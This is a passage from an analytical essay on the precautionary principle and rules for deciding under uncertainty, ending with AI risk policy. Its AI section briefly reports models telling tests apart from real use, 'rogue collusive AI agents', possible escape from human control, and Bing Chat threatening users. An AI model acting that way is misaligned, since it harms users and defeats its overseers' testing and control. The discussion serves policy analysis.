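3. Regulating it might also cause such harm, and so might any partial measure.
4. The strong version therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

Most of the dispute is over the third step. Sunstein describes several ways regulation can do harm. It can take away benefits, as when long safety trials keep a useful drug from patients. It can also replace one risk with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and a costly limit on arsenic in public water may drive people to private wells that contain more of it.

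Regulation may also kill people by making them poorer. Published estimates range from one death for every $7 million spent to one for every $50 million. In 2001 the US government was considering a stricter arsenic limit that would cost over $200 million a year. On those estimates, the expense would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year, while the cleaner water might save as few as six lives or more than a hundred. The net effect could range from nearly a hundred lives saved a year to more than twenty lost. Sunstein accepts that the link between spending and deaths is disputed. But if speculative evidence of harm from arsenic is enough to trigger a strong version of the principle, so is speculative evidence of harm from the arsenic limit.

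In practice people do use the principle to reach definite conclusions. Sunstein argues that they can do this because they look at only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, tend to assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

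Critics usually reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man. The economist Alan Randall points out that most versions cover only severe threats, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. He cites histories of hazards such as asbestos, where regulators plainly acted too late. But those histories come from a collection of late responses, so they are poor evidence of how often regulation does more harm than good. The Seas at Risk text also comes close to the version Sunstein attacks, as does testimony he quotes from the president of Friends of the Earth, who told the US Senate in 2002 that governments should block a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Sunstein's objection succeeds against any version with a very low knowledge condition, but it may fail against one that requires better evidence.

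Moving the burden of proof creates a further problem when the response is itself risky. As the proponent of mass vaccination in 1976, the US government would have had to show under the Wingspread rule that the vaccine was safe before using it against a possible pandemic. The rule treats doing nothing as the safe choice, which is much more reasonable for a new pesticide than for an approaching epidemic.

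### Steel's consistency test

Steel accepts that a careless version of the precautionary principle can forbid everything, and adds two requirements to prevent this. The principle must be consistent, meaning that it must not both recommend and advise against the same precaution. It must also be efficient, meaning that the government chooses the cheapest precaution that the principle can consistently recommend.

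To build a version of the precautionary principle for a particular problem, a government first chooses a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as harm. It then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which that version is consistent. If evidence that weak would count against the remedy as well as the threat, the standard has to rise, but uncertainty must not justify endless delay.

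Suppose, for example, that the target for swine flu in March 1976 was to avoid 10,000 preventable deaths. By the earlier estimate, vaccinating half the country would have prevented about 11,500 deaths in a pandemic like the one in 1968, so doing nothing might have missed the target.

If the precautionary principle counts every harm that nobody has ruled out, it rejects both vaccinating and not vaccinating. Nobody had ruled out a vaccine that would kill one person in 10,000, or 10,000 people among 100 million. If the principle counts only harms similar to ones that have happened before, it supports vaccination without contradiction. The last two comparable flu viruses had both caused pandemics, while no flu vaccine had killed anywhere near one in 10,000 recipients.

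Steel's efficiency requirement could then favour storing the vaccine, which was cheaper than injecting it. A late campaign would have had to save just over 1,500 of the 11,500 lives to keep preventable deaths below 10,000, but more than 6,500 to keep them below 5,000. Steel's method shows which harms to take seriously, but the choice between storing and injecting still depends heavily on the government's target.

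His test also works only if there is better evidence for one harm than for the other. If the evidence is equally good, both harms meet any given standard or neither does, and the government has to find another remedy or another way to compare them. Randall suggests requiring less evidence before starting a remedy that will itself produce evidence. The American benchmarks for asteroids follow the same pattern, with a lower threshold for a survey than for a deflection.

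### Peterson's incoherence result

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson offered a formal argument that nobody could repair the principle as a rule for choosing between actions. His proof does not need numerical probabilities, only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions that Peterson combined. In plain words, they are:

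- If one action is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe, prefer the other. (The two catastrophes must be equally bad, and neither negligibly unlikely.)
- If the prospects for ordinary benefits get worse, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.
- Never prefer one action to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- Rank all the actions consistently, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

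Peterson proved that no rule can meet all four. Since he considered the last three reasonable, he rejected the first, the precautionary one.

Boyer-Kassem accepts that the contradiction follows from the conditions, but he rejects the conditions. Comparing actions in this way requires a decision-maker to list every possible outcome, but some supporters of the principle care most about outcomes that nobody foresaw, such as the damage that refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer. He also rejects the condition on trade-offs. The contradiction is unsurprising, because anyone who believes that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe will deny that condition from the start.

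Boyer-Kassem's other objection is that Peterson's precautionary condition depends only on the probability of the most likely way each action could end in catastrophe. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two repair plans. One plan would kill the repair team in a single scenario with a 10% chance, while the other would kill them in any of five scenarios with a 4% chance each. Peterson's condition favours the second plan because 4% is lower than 10%, although that plan's total risk is 20%. Peterson replied to these objections, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) defended them in a second article.

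Peterson would keep the principle as a guide to belief. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes his proposal, which includes a preference for false positives and a rule to consider the views of all the experts. This would suit a volcano observatory deciding how seriously to take an unusual reading. But a government that leaned towards believing in every danger would also believe in the dangers of its own response, and would face Sunstein's problem again.

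### Stefánsson's limits on the principle

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, derives Peterson's result from weaker assumptions. He drops the third condition and requires only that a large enough benefit could justify some increase in the chance of catastrophe, rather than an exact balance between the two. This change also answers Steel's objection that nobody can strike an exact balance using rough categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence".

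The contradiction comes from adding up small steps. Suppose that regulators ignore differences of less than one percentage point in the chance of catastrophe. They compare five policies with chances of 1.0%, 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.2%, and each policy brings enough extra prosperity to be at least as good as the one before it, so the last is at least as good as the first. But the last policy's chance of catastrophe is 1.2 points higher, so the precautionary rule requires regulators to prefer the first.

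A fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe avoids this contradiction but can let separate risks add up to more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a regulator considers ten chemicals, each with an independent 0.2% chance of causing the same disaster. Each chemical passes, but together they carry a risk of about 2%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to assess together all the chemicals that anyone might ever propose, which Stefánsson says is not feasible. A limit on each year's risk has a similar flaw, since a risk of 0.9% a year never exceeds a 1% limit but adds up to 8.6% over ten years. The cost-loss rule avoids this problem because it has no fixed limit and instead weighs the risk in each decision against the cost of removing it.

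Supporters of the principle can avoid both results by refusing every trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. Stefánsson finds that too implausible to discuss seriously, and governments don't behave that way. Italy, for example, lets people live around Vesuvius. The results also don't apply to some versions of the principle, including rules about which arguments count, such as Rio's, rules about what to believe, and rules for choices made in complete ignorance of which outcomes are more likely. They count most against versions that use a sharp cut-off to choose an action but still claim to allow for benefits.

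### Precaution for and against moving an asteroid

The precautionary principle sometimes supports both intervening against a danger and leaving it alone. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (Boley and Byers, 2021) gives the example of the asteroid Apophis, which poses no threat for at least a century but will pass near several keyholes in April 2029. Many teams want to send spacecraft to it before then, and a spacecraft that accidentally hit it might push it towards a later impact.

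Boley and Byers conclude that precaution requires close coordination and, in extreme cases, tight limits on what a mission may do. But nobody is clearly in charge. SMPAG, the space agencies' planning group, cannot stop a mission, and private companies need not consult it. Boley and Byers want national regulators to require this consultation before licensing a launch.

Boley and Byers then use the same principle to ask whether a space agency should move an asteroid that poses no known threat into a safer orbit. In their simulations, a small shift in one direction would keep Apophis further from Earth over the next hundred years, but would also bring it closer to a group of keyholes. A shift the other way would avoid the known keyholes but improve little on the present orbit. A gravity tractor could make such a shift by changing the asteroid's speed by about 0.03 millimetres a second over a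 year, if it started by around 2026. But if it failed partway, it could leave the asteroid in a keyhole. They recommend neither moving Apophis nor severely restricting visits to it.

The versions of the principle give different advice about the same asteroid:

| Version | Visiting Apophis | Moving it to a safer orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Do not delay cost-effective safeguards | Do not delay a cost-effective move |
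| Wingspread | Wait until the planners show that the visit is safe | Wait until the planners show that the move is safe |
| Sunstein's strong version | Forbidden, because the spacecraft might crash | Forbidden, and so is leaving it alone |
| Steel | Allow visits, with safeguards against a collision | Leave it alone |

Steel's version gives a clear answer here because the evidence for the two dangers is uneven. Astronomers know how a collision could push Apophis towards a keyhole, but they have ruled out an impact with Earth for a century if the asteroid stays on its present course. A standard such as "a known mechanism that nobody has ruled out" therefore counts the danger from a careless mission but not the danger from leaving the asteroid alone. Efficiency then favours the least burdensome adequate safeguard, which is probably a consultation and a safe distance rather than a ban.

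The answer is less clear if Apophis lies in a narrow safe gap between keyholes, which Boley and Byers also consider. The Wingspread rule would still put the whole burden on whoever wanted to move it. Steel's test might favor neither choice, since both the present orbit and a failed mission could lead to an impact by the same mechanism. To reduce both risks, Boley and Byers suggest flying a gravity tractor beside the asteroid. This would let astronomers measure its orbit precisely, and they could abandon the move if the path remained too uncertain.

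When responding and waiting could both do serious harm, Steel's version is the most usable of the four, because it holds the response to the same standard as the threat. The US benchmark for deflecting an asteroid includes a similar requirement that the mission be much more likely to help than to harm. If the evidence for both harms is equally good, the government has to compare their probabilities. Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting Earth if left alone, and a mission to deflect it has a 5% chance of failing but otherwise removes the danger. The mission lowers the overall risk as long as a failure would leave the chance of impact below 20%. Astronomers can often estimate these probabilities, but for a new virus or technology there may be no reliable estimate for either responding or waiting.

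## Deciding when no reliable probability can be given

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and for some threats nobody has a reliable one. It also gives strange results when the possible loss is so large that even a tiny probability triggers a response. The rule is a simple application of expected utility theory, which holds that a rational person chooses the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and unbounded value among four major challenges to that theory.

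### Where the cost-loss rule breaks down

In the earlier example, the response costs 10, would prevent a loss of 1,000, and has a trigger of 1%. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%. The expected loss is 1 on the lower estimate and 50 on the higher one, so the government should do nothing if it believes the first group and respond if it believes the second. It could average the two estimates to get 2.55%, but that figure has no more evidence behind it than the other two.

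Farber explains in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022) that the probability of a catastrophe is often hard or impossible to estimate because the event is extremely rare or, like the crossing of a climate tipping point, has never happened. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. American regulators have relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, but according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), decision science still has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes.

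The principle of insufficient reason, an old suggestion, treats every outcome as equally likely. The probabilities then depend on how someone lists the outcomes. If the list for La Soufrière is "eruption of magma" and "no eruption of magma", the chance of a magma eruption is 50%. Splitting the second entry into "steam explosions only" and "nothing" lowers that chance to 33%, although nobody has learned anything new about the volcano.

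Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt it wherever the true figure lies. A range doesn't help when the trigger for acting falls inside it, such as a 1% trigger when the estimated probability is between 0.1% and 5%.

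Enormous losses cause a different problem. If a threat could kill all eight billion people alive, the loss at $1 million a life, close to the figure for Vesuvius, would be $8,000 trillion. Removing a one-in-10,000 chance of that loss would be worth $800 billion. A government with $100 billion to spend could justify using its whole budget on that threat, or on any other threat with the same estimate. Two hundred such threats would justify spending $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. A flood with a 10% chance of doing $500 billion of damage would rank below all of them, because its expected loss is only $50 billion.

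The government could stay within its budget by ranking threats by the expected loss each dollar prevents, but the ranking would depend on guessed probabilities. If the chance of one threat is one in ten million rather than one in ten thousand, removing it is worth $800 million instead of $800 billion, and no record of past events could show which probability is right.

A person giving a warning can also inflate the claimed loss without limit. If officials put the probability at one in a billion, that person can describe a catastrophe a thousand times worse, and the expected loss rises unless officials cut the probability by a factor of a thousand. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Officials can limit the problem by capping the loss. With a cap of $8,000 trillion, a one-in-a-billion threat justifies spending at most $8 million. But a cap based on the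 people alive today leaves out everyone who might have lived later.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

The maximin rule needs no probabilities. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated it in 2006 with a choice between two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would take the second.

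Gardiner did not recommend maximin for every decision. He adapted three conditions from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.

He added that the outcomes must be realistic.

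The March 1976 order for swine flu vaccine comes close to meeting these conditions. The advisers regarded their estimates as hunches, the vaccine was cheap compared with the federal budget, and the worst outcome was a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. This was also realistic, given the pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

The rule's second condition requires a judgement about costs, even though the rule uses no probabilities. The evacuation of Guadeloupe that August fails this condition. Experts disagreed about the probability and the worst outcome was terrible, but the evacuation was so expensive that nobody could say the islanders cared little about the cost. Gardiner thought climate change met the condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds this implausible, since rapid cuts could raise energy prices and push people into poverty.

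The guaranteed minimum poses a further difficulty because a response may fail. If a government orders a vaccine that turns out not to work, it suffers the pandemic and also loses its money. That is slightly worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing, so a government following strict maximin would not order the vaccine. The order meets Gardiner's conditions only if the government can rule out this failure.

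The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Adding iron acetate to a dying lake might save it, be unnecessary or fail. The lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice.

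Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. Regret is the gap between an outcome and the best the decision-maker could have achieved in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical needlessly gives a regret of 5, while withholding it when it would have worked gives a regret of 7, so under this rule the decision-maker should add it.

Minimax regret is better suited to responses that might fail, but using it amounts to assuming a probability of catastrophe. If a response is fully effective, responding to a false alarm leads to a regret of *C*, and failing to respond to a real catastrophe leads to a regret of *L* − *C*. A government using the rule therefore responds whenever *C* is less than half of *L*, just as it would if it believed the chance of catastrophe was 50%.

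### Harsanyi's objection and Sunstein's limited defence

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions, such as never crossing a street. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the other job.

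Harsanyi's deeper objection to maximin is that a single outcome determines the whole decision, however unlikely it is. He accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible results, but only when comparing average outcomes would give nearly the same ones. The vaccine order is a fairly good example, since the cost-loss rule would also have justified it on the advisers' higher estimates.

Sunstein replies that the objection assumes the probabilities are available. The New Yorker can look up how often planes crash, but a government facing a new virus may have nothing comparable. Many economists think this difference doesn't matter. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars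 and strangers. Those probabilities would describe the dogs' behavior without measuring how dangerous the cars are.

Sunstein's defence of maximin is narrow. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy". In 2024 he suggested asking how much worse one option's worst outcome is than the other's, and how much the government would give up by avoiding it. Suppose allowing a new technology could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, although $10 million is a trivial loss for a large country. If the worst outcome were a million deaths and the best were slightly cheaper packaging, a ban would be easy to defend.

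Answering these questions requires only rough estimates of the gains and losses, which governments can often make even when they cannot estimate probabilities. But the answers are clear only when the gains and losses differ greatly in size. Sunstein also imagines a society facing as many as 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and the same number of lesser hazards with probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, removing even one catastrophic hazard might leave nothing to spend on the lesser ones. This example is in tension with his closing remark that if we take too many precautions, "well, so be it".

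He also concedes that complete ignorance is rare. Officials may know only that a risk is between 1% and 5%, but maximin doesn't use that information.

### The Ellsberg experiment and worst-case expected value

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each holding 100 balls, all either red or black. One urn contains 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins a prize if the colours match. Most people would rather draw from the urn with the known mix, whether they have to bet on red or on black.

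No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when betting on red seems to think fewer than half of its balls are red. Avoiding it when betting on black implies that fewer than half are black, and they cannot both be true. This is evidence against Friedman's picture of behaviour, though it does not show that people are choosing rationally.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits the pattern. The decision-maker considers every probability that seems plausible, calculates each option's average result under each one, and judges the option by its worst average. If between 30 and 70 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn could be red, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of 30%, compared with 50% for the known urn.

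The rule gives a clear answer to the earlier dispute between 0.1% and 5%. The table also includes the option of waiting for a perfect test and responding late:

| Option | Expected cost at 0.1% | Expected cost at 5% | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Respond now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, if a late response prevents 90% of the loss | 0.11 | 5.5 | 110 |
| Wait, if a late response prevents 30% of the loss | 0.71 | 35.5 | 710 |

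If a late response would prevent 90% of the loss, the government should wait, because even at a 5% chance of catastrophe, waiting has a lower expected loss than responding now. If a late response would prevent only 30%, the government should respond now. Maximin favours responding now in both cases, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, because the worst outcome of responding now is a loss of only 10.

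If the government cannot wait, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the cost-loss rule applied to the highest probability in the range. The government would pay up to 50 for the response, compared with almost 1,000 under maximin. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, recommends something similar. If science supports a range from 0.001% to 10%, a cautious government should plan for 10%.

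This approach is weak because whoever sets the top of the range controls the decision. In Guadeloupe the estimates ran from Tazieff's "extremely low" to the prefect's near certainty, so a government that used the whole range would have sided with the prefect. As a compromise, Gajdos and colleagues (2008) suggest shrinking the range towards its middle by an amount that depends on how much the decision-maker dislikes imprecision. Shrinking 0.1–5% by half gives about 1.3–3.8%. A response costing 40 would then no longer be worthwhile, since the expected loss from doing nothing would be at most 38. But someone still has to choose how far to shrink the range.

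### Ruin and survivable losses

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb thinks some losses need a separate rule. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) define ruin as a loss from which no recovery is possible, such as human extinction. A city can rebuild after a flood and learn from it, but ruin leaves no later period in which gains could make up for the loss.

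Averages can hide the risk of ruin. Suppose a gambler stakes everything in each round, with a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing it all. On average, wealth grows by 8.9% a round, but after 100 rounds 63% of such gamblers have nothing, and after 500 rounds more than 99% do. A few very rich survivors keep the average high.

Taleb and colleagues apply the same reasoning to society. If an activity carries a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin each time, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 repetitions and 63% after 10,000, even though each repetition looks reasonable on its own. They conclude that nobody should take such a risk without being nearly certain that the activity is safe, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it.

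They also argue that ruin lasts forever and is therefore an infinite loss, so any chance of it outweighs any benefit. But infinity multiplied by one in ten is the same as infinity multiplied by one in a trillion, so a government would have no reason to prefer the much safer of two options. The argument from repetition is better because it works with finite losses, but it requires the risk to continue without shrinking quickly. If a new technology carried a 1% chance of ruin in its first year and the chance halved every year, the total would never reach 2%.

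Taleb and colleagues restrict their rule to harm that can spread worldwide. They include genetically modified crops, which can reproduce and spread, but exclude vaccination and small-scale nuclear power, whose harms they consider local. They also warn against trying to prevent ruin by adding a new intervention, because its side effects may create the risk it was meant to remove. They prefer to stop the dangerous activity or put up barriers that keep the damage local. Taleb and two co-authors followed this approach in January 2020 when they called for travel restrictions to contain the new coronavirus. The approach is much less useful against an asteroid, because there is no activity to stop and the only response is an intervention.

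Grist's *Dealing with the rational fear about GMOs and global catastrophe* raises the main objection, which is that almost anything alive could lead to ruin. Ordinary plant breeding also creates organisms that reproduce and spread. Evolution has caused global disasters too, as when early microbes filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. If every form of farming carries some chance of ruin, and giving up farming means starvation, people still have to compare the risks.

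Taleb and colleagues reply that nature has survived trillions of small variations, so we can treat the risk from ordinary ones as practically zero. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about probability, so the dispute is then over which risks are small enough to ignore. A writer for The NESS (2014), a sceptics' society, would tolerate almost no risk of extinction but would still run an experiment with a trillion-to-one chance of destroying the Earth.

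Formal work also counts against putting the avoidance of catastrophe ahead of everything else. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) extends Peterson's incoherence result to cases where nobody can say which of certain outcomes is more likely. One version of the precautionary principle treats two plans as equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. This conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, a plan with a better chance of an ordinary good outcome is preferable. Supporters can avoid this conflict by using ordinary benefits to break ties, but they would still have to reject a huge benefit if it came with the slightest extra chance of catastrophe.

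### Whether a threat must be realistic, and who must show it

Every rule in this section can justify almost anything if imaginary threats count. Gardiner therefore requires the outcomes to be realistic, and Hopster finds that writers on precaution agree on some minimum of this kind. It seems hard to judge whether a threat is realistic if nobody knows its probability, but Hopster answers that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. A geologist may be unable to choose between 1% and 20% and still be sure that the chance is not one in a billion.

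Evidence that a threat is realistic can include a known mechanism, a precedent, several independent lines of evidence or agreement among experts. Armero had a precedent in the lahar of 1845 and a mechanism in the ice on the volcano. Hopster contrasts the feared health effects of 5G networks, which lack a credible scientific basis, with the possible harms of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which deserve investigation. Once a threat meets this minimum standard, he would accept weaker evidence for worse catastrophes, but severity cannot make up for having no evidence at all.

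It is unclear how much a warning should count when the model behind it may be wrong. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the model has only a 20% chance of being sound. Hopster would multiply the two to get 2%, provided that the outcome is already the worst realistic one. Carter and Peterson (2015) object that doubts about a model seem to call for more caution, not less. Multiplying also leaves out the chance of catastrophe if the model is wrong. If that chance is 1%, the total is 2.8%.

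The same correction matters even more for reassuring estimates. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious error, and the risk in those cases is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

A minimum set too high is also dangerous, because the ignored risks can add up, as they do with Stefánsson's ten chemicals.

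A columnist in Daily Maverick (2019) objects to making companies prove that their products are safe, because nobody can prove a negative. No number of safe trials can show that a danger doesn't exist, although one example can show that it does. This objection applies only if the company must prove safety with certainty. A fair procedure would ask critics to show that a threat is realistic, for instance by identifying a plausible mechanism, and then require the company to show that its product is safe enough. Hopster allows this shift in the burden of proof once the threat passes the minimum.

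Natural threats have no proponent who can take over the burden of proof. A government that waits for others to show that the danger is realistic may be waiting for evidence that only it can afford to collect. For example, the residents of Armero probably could not have bought the seismographs that Tomblin recommended for Ruiz.

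## Acting on incomplete evidence about AI risk

Unlike a volcano, an AI system has a developer, whom a government can ask to show that the system is safe. But the developer also holds much of the evidence, and the systems change faster than researchers can study them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", while those that wait for firm proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report draws on more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations.

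Acting early has an additional drawback with AI. The evacuation of Guadeloupe was expensive, but it ended after a few months. A badly designed AI law could stay in force for years and still fail to protect anyone when the danger came.

### Why the evidence comes late

At the end of 2025, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the limit was under ten minutes. At that rate, if a study takes 18 months to run and publish, the agents available when it comes out can handle jobs about five times as long as the tested agents could.

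Reassurances also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to permanently escape human control. By September Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, was warning in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers had lost control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Schiff was arguing for legislation, and temporarily losing control of an agent is much less serious than being unable to regain it. Even so, the February judgement needed to be re-examined within seven months.

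Tests before release are also a poor guide to what happens afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Benchmarks often make a system look more useful than it is, because real work is messier than a test. But tests may also miss dangerous abilities, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Even an accurate measure of ability can leave the risk unclear. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This skill helps both attackers and defenders, and nobody knows which will gain more.

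Some evidence stays inside companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from it.

### GPT-2 and a claimed false alarm

OpenAI faced an early version of the dilemma in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had already dismissed the warning as hype, and sceptics still cite GPT-2 as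 a false alarm.

For GPT-2, the label is mostly fair. After OpenAI lifted its restriction, the full model circulated freely without doing much visible harm, whereas the year 2000 repairs stayed in place, so nobody could see what would have happened without them. OpenAI's delay could not have protected anyone for long, because by August two young researchers at Brown University had built their own version with about $50,000 of computing.

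The decision to delay release still looks reasonable given what OpenAI knew. A company that waits can still release a model later, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Epstein's result on irreversible choices implies that the prospect of learning more was a reason to wait. The nine-month delay had little downside for OpenAI, and researchers used the time to study how convincing the text was and how to detect it. The type of harm OpenAI feared was also real, even if GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of it. Bengio and colleagues report that people now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, though there are no reliable figures on how often.

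### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, argued in the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools.

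The best argument for this position is that large policies are hard to reverse and easy to aim at the wrong danger. Britain's first response to Covid-19 followed a plan for influenza, and a licensing system designed for today's AI models could fit the next ones just as badly. The cost-loss rule also supports this position, unless the more expensive policy would prevent a much larger loss. If one policy costs ten times as much as another but would prevent a loss a hundred times as large, the more expensive policy should have the lower trigger.

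The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor are more doubtful of speculative risks. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends making society more resilient instead of restricting who can build powerful models.

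The case for resilience is strong because it does not depend on a forecast. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon, whichever AI model the attacker uses. Better security for hospital computers also protects against ordinary criminals, so there would be little to regret if the AI threat never materialized. Restrictions on developers would leave fewer people in control of a powerful technology, and they would not affect models that are already public. Bengio and colleagues also support resilience, as one of several layers of protection, because they expect other precautions to fail sometimes.

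Resilience works best when society can recover from the first disaster and learn from it. Taleb and colleagues' argument about ruin applies to any catastrophe that leaves no chance to do so. Doubting that anyone can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe doesn't justify relying on recovery, because that would require showing that the probability is low enough.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before making rules can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and a disaster without precedent leaves no data until it happens. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of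 up to 28% per flight. Counting all 24 earlier flights in the shuttle programme lowers that limit only to about 12%.

They also compare the calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent decades stressing scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to AI businesses that it did not disclose. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels has the same weakness as Randall's histories of asbestos and similar hazards, because it includes only dangers that turned out to be real.

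Casper and colleagues want the first rules to produce evidence about AI risk. They list 15 goals, such as registering powerful models, requiring independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these require companies to document what they do without restricting it. Governments would find out sooner if the fears are justified, and companies would mainly have done extra paperwork if the fears prove exaggerated.

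The two sides now largely agree on this point. In 2025 the seventeen researchers and three new co-authors published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They too asked governments to encourage testing before release, greater transparency and legal protection for outside researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments need not see a harm before acting on it, just as nobody had to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage.

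California's laws followed a similar path. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, saying that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. He then commissioned the California report. SB 1047's successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety plans of this kind.

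Both sides can cite events from 2026. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, but changed their attitude after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. New evidence did change policy, as Bommasani and colleagues would hope. But it came only after the model existed, and from the company that built it, which could have announced less. The two sides still disagree about what governments and companies should do before such evidence arrives.

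### If-then commitments

One answer is to agree on the response before the evidence comes in. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this an if-then commitment in 2024. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready.

An if-then commitment is triggered by a test result instead of a probability. This makes agreement easier, because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on what would count as a warning. A sceptic who thinks that AI will never help an amateur build a weapon can accept an expensive safeguard because they expect it will never be required.

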